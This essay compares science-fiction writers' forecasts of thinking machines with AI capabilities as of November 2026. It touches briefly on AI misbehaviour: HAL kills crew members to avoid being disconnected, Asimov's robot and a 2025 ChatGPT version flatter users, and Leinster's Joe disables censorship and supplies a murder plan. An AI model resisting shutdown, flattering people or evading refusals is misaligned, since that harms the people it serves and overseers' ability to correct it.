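# Science-fiction writers' forecasts of machine intelligence: how they changed and how accurate they were

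## What counts as a forecast and how it is scored

Since the 1940s science-fiction writers have described machines that think as well as people do, or better. Many of them also said, in essays and interviews, whether they expected such machines and how soon. Some of these statements predate 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues named the research field of artificial intelligence. Several writers discussed the subject for decades and changed their minds in public. Their statements are dated, and most are now old enough to check.

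Most of the material comes from five writers. Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), an American biochemist, introduced the Three Laws of Robotics in his robot stories and also wrote hundreds of other books, most of them non-fiction. The British writer Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) proposed communications satellites in 1945 and later helped to create HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Robert Heinlein (1907–1988), a former American naval officer, wrote *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), which centres on a computer that becomes conscious. Fans and critics call these three writers the Big Three. Stanislaw Lem (1921–2006), the Polish novelist who wrote *Solaris*, approached machine intelligence more as a philosopher, both in fiction and in the treatise *Summa Technologiae* (1964). Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and computer scientist, used the word "singularity" for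 the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee.

For scoring, a forecast is a statement about the future that its author offers as likely and that later events can show to be right or wrong. Much of what science-fiction writers wrote about machines does not fit this definition.

### Four claims in one sentence

A prediction such as "Machines will one day be as intelligent as we are" can include up to four claims: whether anyone can build such a machine, the order in which machines will gain abilities, when this will happen, and how the machines will affect work, politics or daily life. People who quote old predictions tend not to separate these claims.

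Suppose a novelist predicts in 1960 that a machine will beat the world chess champion, that this will happen by 1980, that machines will learn to make beds well before then, and that people will lose interest in chess afterwards. She is right that a machine could win, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but that was seventeen years after her deadline. She has the order backwards, because no robot in 2026 makes beds dependably in an ordinary house. She is also wrong about the effects, because enormous numbers of people still play chess. Recording her forecast only as a correct prediction of Deep Blue would leave out three of its four claims.

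The kinds of claim also differ in how they can be scored. A claim that something is possible is almost impossible to prove wrong, since its author can always ask for more time, but a single working machine refutes a claim of impossibility. A claim about the order of developments can be scored without dates. Claims about a machine's effects can't be scored until the machine exists, which is awkward because Asimov, for one, thought effects were the part most worth predicting. His example, in a 1965 essay, was predicting the parking problem rather than the car.

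### Stories, essays and interviews

A story is weak evidence of what its author expected. In *Isaac Asimov* (1976), a filmed conversation at a New York state college by Asimov, Fitz Gerald and colleagues, Asimov said that writers often believe the point of a story, but not always. He had written dozens of robot stories to show that sensible engineers would build safe robots. Then somebody asked him for the ultimate robot story, and the only way he could think of to write it was to get round his own Three Laws and let the robots become a danger. Indignant fans wrote to ask how he could do this. He answered that he had thought of a dramatic story and was not going to let his beliefs get in the way.

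Asimov's best-known failed forecast is the story *Everest* (1953), which he wrote at one sitting on 7 April 1953 in the Chicago office of the magazine *Universe Science Fiction*. In the story, climbers keep failing to reach the summit because the Abominable Snowmen are Martians who keep them off it. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit that May. The magazine still ran the story in December, with an opening blurb that conceded the ascent and promised readers the real truth about it. Asimov joked about this for years. In a talk preserved as *Five College Forum; Raw Footage of a Lecture by Isaac Asimov*, he said his chief qualification for discussing the future was that he was the only man living who had predicted that nobody would ever climb Everest months after somebody had done it.

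By the definition above, "Everest" is not a forecast. Asimov needed an idea quickly and got thirty dollars for the story, and there is no evidence that he thought the mountain could not be climbed. It is still remembered as a failed prediction, partly because he told it so well.

The lecture also shows the trouble with spoken evidence. In the machine-made transcript, Asimov says he visited Chicago in 1952 and gives the gap as five months, but the magazine's dates indicate 1953 and seven months. The mistake may be his or the software's, and a reader with only the transcript could not tell which. Interviews are also limited because they record a person's answers to someone else's questions on a single day. Asimov told his Brockport interviewers that in 1938, the year of the Munich Agreement, he had argued for fighting a superior invader to the death, but that the hydrogen bomb had since changed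 his mind about such choices. He said he might answer the same question differently at different times of his life.

Essays are better for scoring than interviews or stories because writers speak for themselves, have time to check their claims, and leave a printed date. But essays are biased toward predicting change, since editors who commission articles about the world in fifty years don't want to be told it will be much the same. An interview is good evidence of what a writer thought that week, while a story is good evidence of what a writer could imagine and of what they took for granted, which can be more revealing than their deliberate predictions.

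### Horizon, resolution and hit rate

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the statement and the date it speaks of. A forecast made in 1964 about 2014 has a horizon of fifty years. Resolution is the decision, made afterwards, whether a forecast came true, failed, or is too ambiguous to call. The hit rate then sums up a set of resolved forecasts:

hit rate = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

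The formula excludes ambiguous forecasts, and excluding them can change the hit rate considerably. Suppose a judge finds that, of twenty forecasts by one writer, six are correct, four incorrect and ten ambiguous. The hit rate is 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60 per cent. A stricter judge who counted the ambiguous ones as failures would report 30 per cent for the same forecasts.

The formula also gives no extra credit for difficult predictions. In his lecture, Asimov advised that the only safe course is to predict the obvious, and he predicted that the Earth's population would go up. A writer who follows this advice can score close to 100 per cent without telling readers anything new. For that reason, the research firm Arb Research also rated the difficulty of each prediction when it scored the Big Three.

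The first of two problems that come up with every writer is vague wording. In the same lecture, Asimov said he felt we would have nuclear fusion "before long", and that a large power plant would then take perhaps thirty years more. "Before long" could mean five years or fifty, and the thirty years start from an event he did not date. In forecasts of machine intelligence, the verbs are vague as well as the dates. To decide whether a machine "thinks" or "understands", a judge must also settle a philosophical dispute.

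The other problem is that people remember the striking hits and misses and forget the rest. Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* is an example. Clarke said in 1964 that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand, and in 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Heinlein, writing in December 1940, imagined a secret American project to build a weapon that could destroy a city by 1945. Both forecasts are impressive, though Heinlein's weapon was radioactive dust and his target was Berlin, which the article treats as minor errors. The article also doesn't count what else the two men predicted, so readers can't work out a hit rate. "Everest" is a miss that people remember in the same selective way. The remedy is to collect every forecast in a given source before checking how any of them turned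 out, and then score them all.

### The machines the writers could see

A judge also needs to know which machines and components existed when a writer made a forecast. Tommy Flowers and his team had Colossus, an electronic code-breaking machine, working in Britain by early 1944, but the government kept it secret for decades. The public learned of the electronic computer in February 1946, when the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, which filled a large room. Physicists at Bell Laboratories built the first transistor in December 1947. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit, several components on one piece of semiconductor, in 1958. From 1975, hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800, a personal computer in kit form. Apple released the Apple II in 1977, and IBM released its Personal Computer in 1981.

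In deep learning, a network of many layers is trained on examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The approach has older roots, but it came to dominate the field after 2012, when such a network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large language models are deep-learning systems that learn to continue text. They developed from a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and most people first encountered one after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Vinge was the only one of the five writers still alive at that time.

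### What machines can do in late 2026

Any verdict on an old forecast depends on the date of the verdict. What follows describes the end of November 2026.

A machine that talks fluently about almost any subject is now an ordinary consumer product. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) describes assistants that lose track of details over long exchanges and give wrong answers in a confident tone. Fiction had led people to expect different faults.

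On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that he worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The first version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed all the main ones. Although mathematicians have yet to digest the proof, and the Clay Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not recognised it, this is research at a level very few humans reach.

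**Programming.** Models write a great deal of working software, but the best model at mathematics is not the best at programming. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score of the models compared, 166. On software engineering, it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. High test scores do not always translate into good performance at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including newer versions of these two, real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

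**Long tasks without help.** The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. (This is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast.) The time horizon has been doubling about every four months. That rate looks solid, since *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings in several ways and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a plausible systematic error in the timings would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models,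 so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The sharper objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, against four hours on METR's chart for a leading model of early 2026. He grants that part of the gap comes from differing definitions, because METR times generally skilled people and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. He also adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Still, a gap that wide is hard to explain by definitions alone.

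**AI research.** OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (models that carry out many steps unaided) finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the figure is 35 per cent. The rate varies by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring a training run to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must then fix. At Anthropic, METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*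 (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

AI models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included the task of designing a new test for AI models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff found none of the results useful, but they rated the newest models borderline, while models from a year earlier had been clearly inadequate.

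**Housework.** The robot servant, the genre's oldest promise, is the furthest behind. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the Californian firm Figure sent its humanoid robots into 30 homes they had not trained in, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed 56 per cent of the trials. Figure ran the test itself, and it cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes robot hands as dexterous as human ones and says the difficulty is now doing a task hundreds of times a day for years instead of once.

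People disagree about whether all this amounts to human-level intelligence. In September Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Tests would not have settled the dispute, because scores can depend on the software used with a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

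After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in a post quoted by NDTV that it was a strange superintelligence if it still could not drive a car everywhere unaided, which a seventeen-year-old learns to do in about twenty hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still puts AGI in the future, but his estimate has quickly moved earlier. Tom's Guide reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, and in 2028 or 2029 in a later interview in 2026.

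For scoring, human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do the whole range of human mental work about as well as people do. LeCun's examples are only partly relevant, since driving and housework are not mainly mental work. Hong's result is relevant because the models at the top of the index fell short on one employer's ordinary tasks. On that evidence, machines do not meet the definition in November 2026, though no one should feel sure how far short they fall. A writer who predicted human-level machines by 2000 was therefore wrong, but one who predicted only a machine that could hold a conversation, by a date after 2022, was not.

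## Machines in the stories, set against what was built

In *I, Robot* (1950), Asimov put the first robot that could both move about and talk sense in 2002. A family in the book bought a robot to look after their daughter long before then. Asimov never offered these dates as likely, so they are not forecasts, but they show what he found plausible, including the order in which machines might gain their abilities.

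### The chronology of *I, Robot*

The book links nine magazine stories through a reporter's interview in 2057 with Susan Calvin, who is retiring at seventy-five from U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men. Lawrence Robertson founded the company in 1982, the year she was born. His invention, the positronic brain, is a metal globe about the size of a human brain that replaces miles of relays. At twenty, Calvin watches the company's Alfred Lanning demonstrate the first mobile robot with a voice, a clumsy machine that smells of oil and is bound for the mines on Mercury. She earns her doctorate in 2008 and joins the company as a "robopsychologist".

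The company made Robbie in 1996, without a voice, and sold him as a nursemaid. Two years later he is playing hide-and-seek with eight-year-old Gloria Weston. He covers his eyes, counts a hundred seconds, and then spots a bit of gingham behind a boulder. He carries her on his shoulders and understands everything she says. When he wants a story, he draws a semicircle in the air, and she tells him Cinderella again. Her father, who paid half a year's income for him, thinks Robbie is cleverer than half of his own office staff.

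The story does contain a machine that talks, the Talking Robot, which Gloria finds in a museum on a trip to New York. It is a mass of wiring that cannot move and answers questions in a slow, booming voice. When she tells it that Robbie is a robot too, the idea that it belongs to a class of things burns out half a dozen of its coils. In Asimov's 1998, a family can buy a machine that walks, sees and babysits, but speech requires a roomful of equipment.

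Asimov added the dates when he put the book together in 1950, not when he wrote the stories. "Robbie" first appeared in September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", before Asimov had invented Calvin. In the book, Gloria's father calms his wife by citing the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. He cannot have cited it in the magazine version, because the laws first appeared in print in the fourth robot story, "Runaround" (1942), as Roger Clarke noted in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). Asimov later reprinted the stories without the interview in *The Complete Robot* (1982), which therefore lacks most of the dates.

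| Date in the book | Machine in the story | What existed at that date | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Robertson founds a company to build thinking robots | Factories had used robot arms for two decades | Several companies make humanoid robots |
| 1996–98 | Robbie walks, sees, understands speech and minds a child, but cannot speak | Honda's P2 could walk and climb stairs; most dictation software needed a pause after each word | Humanoids manage about half of simple household jobs in unfamiliar homes; none can safely mind a child alone |
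| 2002 | The first mobile robot that talks sense | The Roomba vacuum cleaner; robots that spoke set phrases | A language model can give a robot fluent conversation |
| 2015 | Robots work on Mercury | Humanoids fell over while opening doors in an American government contest | No robot has worked on Mercury |
| 2032 | A politician who may be a robot wins an election | Still to come | Models can pass for people in short typed conversations; no robot can in person |
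| 2052 | Four giant computers, the Machines, run the world economy | Still to come | No computer does this |

Asimov dated the founding of his fictional robot company too late. By Roger Clarke's account, Joseph Engelberger built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958, more than twenty years before Robertson starts the company in the stories. Asimov dated the robots themselves too early. Machines that can talk sensibly about almost anything reached the public roughly twenty years after his date, and the robot child-minder still doesn't exist thirty years after his. He therefore came closer on conversation, which he had treated as the harder ability.

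Asimov also pictured a different kind of engineering, in which Calvin learns to design brains on paper so that she can predict their responses accurately. Engineers today train a language model on examples and then run tests to find out what it does, and their predictions are often poor. But the job of robopsychologist now looks less fanciful, since some researchers study models much as Calvin studies robots, by questioning them and watching how they behave.

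In "Liar!" (1941), one of Calvin's cases, a mind-reading robot decides that disappointing people would harm them, so it tells them what they want to hear. This is a familiar fault in chatbots, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. The causes differ, because OpenAI's model had picked up the habit from training that rewarded answers people liked, whereas Asimov's robot read people's minds and was trying not to hurt them. Asimov wanted a puzzle for Calvin to solve, so the resemblance is weak evidence of foresight.

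### Moravec's paradox

Real machines were gaining abilities in a different order. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Other researchers had noticed the same thing, but it is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so we do these things well and without noticing. Abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it, and so we think of it as difficult.

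*Happy Birthday, HAL* (Garfinkel, 1997), an article in *Wired*, makes the point from a programmer's perspective. People learn chess from teachers, and a programmer can probably write down anything that one person can teach another in explicit steps. People can't explain how they recognise a face or follow a conversation, so in the 1990s programmers couldn't write software that did either well.

Asimov's Robbie can walk and understands every word, but he cannot make a sound. Putting speech last seems to follow the order in living things. A small child walks and understands a good deal before saying much, and a dog never speaks at all. Gloria's father tells his wife to pretend that Robbie is a dog. Real machines, however, produced speech before they could understand it. In 1961 an IBM computer at Bell Laboratories sang "Daisy Bell" without understanding a word of it.

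Moravec's paradox has held up well for handling objects and walking, but less well for vision. As Moravec would have expected, language models in November 2026 can help with research mathematics, while humanoid robots still struggle to fold towels. But he also listed seeing as hard, and deep learning has made object recognition routine. Everyday conversation, which was hard for Garfinkel's reason, is now among the things machines do best.

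Engineers stopped needing to know how people do a task and instead needed examples of people doing it. The internet holds an enormous amount of text and pictures but almost no record of what a hand feels as it folds a towel, which is probably a large part of why robots lag. If so, the paradox was partly about the limits of hand-written programs, and the gap should narrow as robot companies collect data. If Moravec's evolutionary explanation matters more, housework will stay hard for longer. The evidence so far fits either view.

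### Multivac, the logic and Mike

Asimov's best-known computer, Multivac, is a stationary machine whose name plays on UNIVAC, an American commercial computer of 1951. It appears in several stories from 1955 onwards. In "The Last Question" (1956), it has miles of panels. Two drunken technicians ask it in 2061 whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running down of the universe, but it lacks the data to answer. People ask its successors the same question for trillions of years, until the last of them, which occupies no space, works out the answer after everyone has died.

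In Asimov's story, computers grow for a thousand years before they shrink. Then "molecular valves" replace transistors, and a computer that had covered a hundred square miles fits into part of a spaceship. Kilby demonstrated the integrated circuit two years after the story appeared, and real computers have been shrinking ever since.

In 1985, with personal computers on sale everywhere, Asimov's Multivac would have seemed a failed forecast of how people would reach a powerful computer. The forecast was wrong for some decades but is now roughly right again, because someone who consults a leading language model usually sends the question to a distant building full of processors that millions of other people are also using.

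Murray Leinster (the pen name of Will F. Jenkins) had already imagined terminals in people's homes in "A Logic Named Joe", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1946, according to the Computer History Museum. Given magazine lead times, he must have written it before ENIAC was unveiled that February. In the story, every household has a "logic", which looks like a television with keys. It connects to the "tank", a shared store of recordings and information, and the family uses it to watch programmes and look things up.

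Joe is a logic with a small manufacturing fault, which lets it rearrange the tank's circuits and combine everything ever recorded. It then offers to answer anyone's questions and switches off the censorship that had blocked some answers. It gives people a chemical that sobers them up and a plan for an undetectable murder, and it gives small children advice about sex. A repairman called Ducky saves civilisation by finding Joe and unplugging it.

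Asimov praised the story in a 1982 introduction, quoted in doc.surf's *A Logic Named Joe*, and thought it got things right if the reader changed "logics" to "home computers". He was thinking of the terminal and the network. Since 2022 the second half of the plot has looked at least as accurate, because AI companies now train their models to refuse questions about weapons and poisons, and users keep looking for ways round the refusals. Leinster made an important mistake in having Joe always answer correctly, since present assistants make errors with complete confidence. He gave no year, so nobody can score him on timing.

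Robert Heinlein offered a theory of how a computer might come to think. In *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), set in the 2070s, the authorities on the Moon install a computer to calculate the paths of cargo pods, then keep adding memory and giving it more tasks. In its third year, it passes 15 billion artificial neurons, one and a half times the number Heinlein gives for a human brain, and becomes conscious. It overpays a janitor by ten quadrillion dollars as a joke and makes friends with a technician, who calls it Mike.

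This is a weak theory of how a machine might wake up. Later counts put the human brain closer to 86 billion neurons, and a single modern processor has tens of billions of transistors. A transistor does far less than a neuron, so the comparison is loose, but nobody thinks that a warehouse of processors wakes up once enough of them are connected. Heinlein was more accurate about ability, since language models did become much more capable as companies made them larger. But an untrained network of any size is useless, so the companies also had to train the models on vast amounts of text, and nothing in Mike's awakening corresponds to that training.

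One detail of the plot has proved more accurate than the theory. Mike invents a human leader for the Moon's revolution, Adam Selene, and generates his face and voice on video so well that the public never suspects. People with ordinary computers were making passable fakes of this kind by the early 2020s, half a century before the novel is set.

### HAL 9000

HAL is better evidence than any of these machines, because its creators were trying to predict accurately. Before making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick consulted scientists in universities, industry and NASA, including the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. They wanted a computer as advanced as they could plausibly imagine for 2001. HAL runs the spaceship Discovery, chats with the crew and plays chess with them. It kills four of the five people aboard after two of them discuss disconnecting it.

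In the novel, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997. To mark the date, David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, published *HAL's Legacy*, a book in which researchers judged how close they had come to each of HAL's abilities. Hubbard's *Review of HAL's Legacy* (1997) summarised the chapters most relevant to language, and *HAL Origins* reproduces several chapters, including Stork's survey of the whole field. Stork wrote that HAL did not exist and that even miraculous funding or insight would not produce it by 2001. The online version of Garfinkel's article, *2001 Double Take* (1997), added a deadline for most of the abilities.

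The middle column below condenses these verdicts, and the last applies the same list to the machines of November 2026.

| HAL's ability | Verdict in 1997 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computers beat all but a few dozen grandmasters | Surpassed; a phone can beat the world champion |
| Understanding who said which words | Good with few speakers or a narrow subject | Met, except in very noisy conditions |
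| A natural voice | Adequate for single words, mechanical for sentences | Met |
| Lipreading | Useful only as an aid to sound | Better than professionals in some tests; a whole private conversation through a window is harder |
| Vision | A separate program for each task, and no general description of scenes | Mostly met, with mistakes |
| Conversation and common sense | Far short | Conversation met; lapses of common sense remain |
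| Planning | Hard even with toy blocks | Met for tasks of an hour or two, unreliable beyond that |
| Running a ship for months without error | Feasible for hardware, much harder for software | Not met |

HAL also fails in the last row. In the book's chapter on chess, Murray Campbell, one of the builders of Deep Blue, points out that HAL misstates a move in its game against the astronaut Frank Poole. HAL says "Queen to Bishop three" when it should say "Queen to Bishop six". Campbell did not know whether Kubrick had planted the error as a hint or made a mistake.

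Campbell also worked out how HAL plays. Like a human player, it sets a trap that suits a weaker opponent and settles for a winning move without looking for the fastest one. Deep Blue searched huge numbers of positions, on the assumption that its opponent would always find the best reply. Clarke and Kubrick correctly predicted that the computer would win, but like most researchers in the 1960s, they wrongly expected it to win by reasoning as people do. Campbell was too cautious about his own machine. He thought that strong players would always have a chance until computers could reason, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match four months after HAL's birthday.

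The contributors disagreed most about common sense. Minsky thought the field had wasted its time on narrow expert programs, such as those that play chess. Hubbard reports that Minsky estimated HAL's kind of intelligence was between 4 and 400 years away, a range so wide that almost no outcome could refute it. Ray Kurzweil, who built speech-recognition systems, proposed scanning a human brain and copying it. Doug Lenat had spent more than thirteen years on Cyc, a database into which his staff typed two million pieces of everyday knowledge, such as that dead people stay dead. He hoped that by 2001 Cyc would know enough to keep learning by itself.

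Roger Schank, who studied how people use stories to reason, had once expected a real HAL by 2001, but Deseret News' *Man's Computer Odyssey Is Still Light Years from HAL* (1996) reports that he now saw the book as an obituary for the dream of a humanlike machine. According to Hubbard, he also believed that programs could already hold conversations like HAL's, without cheating, so long as each kept to its own subject. The two views are compatible if he had given up only on a single machine that could talk about everything. Companies later built that machine by training networks on text, with nobody typing in the facts beforehand, so Lenat was right that a computer could learn by reading but wrong about the preparation it would need.

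Garfinkel expected speech recognition as good as HAL's by 2001, a natural voice by about 2002, and lipreading good enough to get the gist of a conversation by about 2007. All three came roughly a decade late or more. In 2016 Microsoft claimed to match professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls, and Google DeepMind produced a strikingly natural voice. That same year, researchers at Oxford and DeepMind trained a lipreading system on BBC television that got about 47 per cent of words right, compared with 12 per cent for a professional. All three advances relied on deep learning, which is why they arrived together although Garfinkel had expected them at different times.

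Garfinkel thought understanding was the hardest problem of all and predicted that it would take ten to thirty years to solve. ChatGPT appeared within that period, which ends in January 2027. If holding a sensible conversation on almost any subject counts as understanding, his longest deadline is the only one that was met.

He got the order wrong, however, because he expected the other abilities to follow once machines had true understanding. Stork likewise argued that a convincing artificial voice would have to understand what it was saying. But convincing voices arrived years before any machine could discuss the words it spoke. Stork also suspected that describing an arbitrary scene, such as Grand Central Station at rush hour, would be among the last mental tasks that computers learned to do well. Language models could do it passably by 2023, when they still handled long plans badly.

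Even a careful judge can reach different verdicts on the same ability. In his 1997 chapter, Stork counted speech and planning among the areas in which computers had matched or passed HAL, provided the task was narrow. In *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (2001), he listed both among the areas where reality had fallen far short. His verdicts changed because he had stopped making allowances for narrow tasks, not because computers had become worse at speaking or planning.

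HAL's feelings cannbe scored this way. The astronauts in the film admit that they cannot tell whether HAL has emotions or a program that imitates them. Current models can also talk movingly about fear, and researchers have no agreed test for whether they feel anything. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether HAL could have the guilty mind that the law requires for murder, which cannot be determined from a list of abilities.

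Stork's most useful criticism of the film is that Clarke and Kubrick did not realize software is separate from the machine it runs on and can make one machine serve any purpose. Discovery's cabins are therefore full of buttons where one good screen would have been enough, and nobody aboard has a portable computer. Leinster and Heinlein missed the same point. Ducky can save the world by unplugging one faulty unit, and Mike exists in one place and is never copied. By contrast, when a company releases a faulty model in 2026, all its users get the same fault at once.

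### Dates and machines that the plot required

In the film, HAL gives its starting date as 1992, five years earlier than in the novel. Garfinkel supposes that Kubrick wanted HAL to be nearly nine when it died, to make the death sadder, and that Clarke saw it would be foolish to send a nine-year-old computer on the most important mission in history. Neither date shows when the two men expected such a computer to exist. Asimov's date of 2002 for the first talking robot has a similar weakness, because he wanted Calvin's career to run from that robot to the Machines, so it had to speak while she was young.

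How fictional machines go wrong is even weaker evidence. Roger Clarke describes the Three Laws as mainly a literary device, and he quotes Asimov's relief that they were just ambiguous enough to keep supplying new conflicts. Laws that worked perfectly would have ended the series, so the robots' misbehaviour is little evidence of what Asimov feared from real ones.

Details that the plot did not need are safer evidence of what a writer expected. The reporter who interviews Calvin boasts that his press service reaches the whole solar system, a potential audience of three billion. Earth's population alone passed eight billion in 2022. Asimov probably gave the number no thought, so it is good evidence of how populous a future he had in mind. Similarly, Discovery's astronauts take notes with pen and paper because it did not occur to anyone on the film that they would use anything else.

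Clarke did not find HAL's lipreading believable. Garfinkel reports that he thought the image of a speaker's face held too little information for a computer ever to read lips, but Stork's chapter says he ruled it out only for the year 2001. Kubrick insisted on the scene because it was dramatic. Stork first got the idea that a computer might read lips from watching it, and he spent years trying to build one that could.

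## Asimov's essays and interviews, 1954 to 1990

Asimov's essays and interviews are better evidence of what he expected from computers than his stories about Robbie or Multivac, because what he said in them didn't have to fit a plot. In *Asimov's robotics FAQ*, he told the readers who kept writing to him that he knew only in the vaguest way how a robot or a computer worked. But he thought about both for half a century, and between 1976 and the mid-1980s he argued that computers would overtake us and also that they probably would not.

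### A housemaid for 2014

Asimov's early non-fiction on robots was more about stories than machines. In "Robots I Have Known", written in 1954 for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*, he complained about the sinister metal men in other people's fiction. Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* recounts how he traced such characters to *R.U.R.*, the Czech play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot" and in which robots overthrow humanity. Asimov preferred to think of robots as machines that engineers design with safeguards, as they do other machines.

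Ten years later, Asimov put dates on his forecasts. On 16 August 1964 the *New York Times* printed his "Visit to the World's Fair of 2014", which he wrote after visiting that year's fair in New York. He thought robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. At IBM's pavilion he had seen a computer translate Russian into English, and he suggested that if machines were already that smart, fifty years might bring a robot housemaid. It would be large, clumsy and slow, but able to pick things up and sort rubbish from things worth keeping. He imagined visitors to the 2014 fair scattering litter on the floor to watch it work.

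Seeing a machine handle language led Asimov to imagine one that cleaned. By 2014 anyone with a phone could get a free, though often clumsy, translation from Russian, while robots that tidied rooms had barely left the laboratory. Like most people before Moravec, Asimov had not noticed that housework was harder to automate than translation.

### Arranged atoms and a computer 600 kilometres wide

By the mid-1970s Asimov was making a much stronger claim, that machines should replace humans once they became intelligent enough to do so. He said this in the Brockport interview of October 1976, printed in *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll 1987), when Jack Wolf asked about the robots in his stories. Asimov also said that sensible people would build in safeguards. He argued that more efficient species had always replaced less efficient ones, and he saw no divine right that kept *Homo sapiens*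 on top. Humans were looking after the Earth so badly, he said, that the sooner they went, the better off other forms of life would be. When Wolf wondered whether humans might leave a planet fit only for robots, Asimov answered that if they had another thirty years, the replacement would come too late.

That was Asimov's view of what ought to happen. His essay "Our Intelligent Tools" gives his reasons for thinking it could happen. The Israeli science site Hayadan has what is almost certainly the full essay, under the title "Our intelligent servants", on its page *The computer and the brain according to Asimov*. The English there is translated from a Hebrew translation, so the argument is more reliable than the wording.

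Asimov begins with size. A household robot needs a computer that fits inside its head, but a computer that stays in one place can be as large as anyone likes. Suppose, then, that engineers keep shrinking the components and also let the whole machine grow. A brain could not grow in this way, because its signals are too slow. The sum is simple:

crossing time = width ÷ signal speed

The fastest nerves carry impulses at about 100 metres a second. Asimov says an impulse crosses the brain in 1/440 of a second, which at that speed implies a brain 23 centimetres long, slightly too long but close. In a brain 15 kilometres long, the impulse would take 15,000 ÷ 100 = 150 seconds, or two and a half minutes. Signals in a computer travel at up to 300,000 kilometres a second. At that speed, they would cross a machine 600 kilometres wide in 600 ÷ 300,000 = 0.002 seconds, or 1/500 of a second, slightly less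 than Asimov allows for the brain.

Light travels three million times as fast as a nerve impulse, so a computer can be three million times as wide as a brain and signals will still cross it in the same time. A computer that wide would have the volume of about 27 billion billion brains.

Some of Asimov's figures need adjusting, but the changes do little to weaken his argument. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the machine's size to 400 kilometres. Most nerve fibres in the brain carry signals much more slowly than 100 metres a second, which would allow a larger machine. More seriously, matching a brain's speed is a low standard for a computer. A modern processor completes about three billion cycles a second, so a signal would take six million cycles to cross Asimov's machine. Companies that build large AI systems pack the processors close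 together partly to reduce such delays. Asimov also does not account for heat, power consumption or cost.

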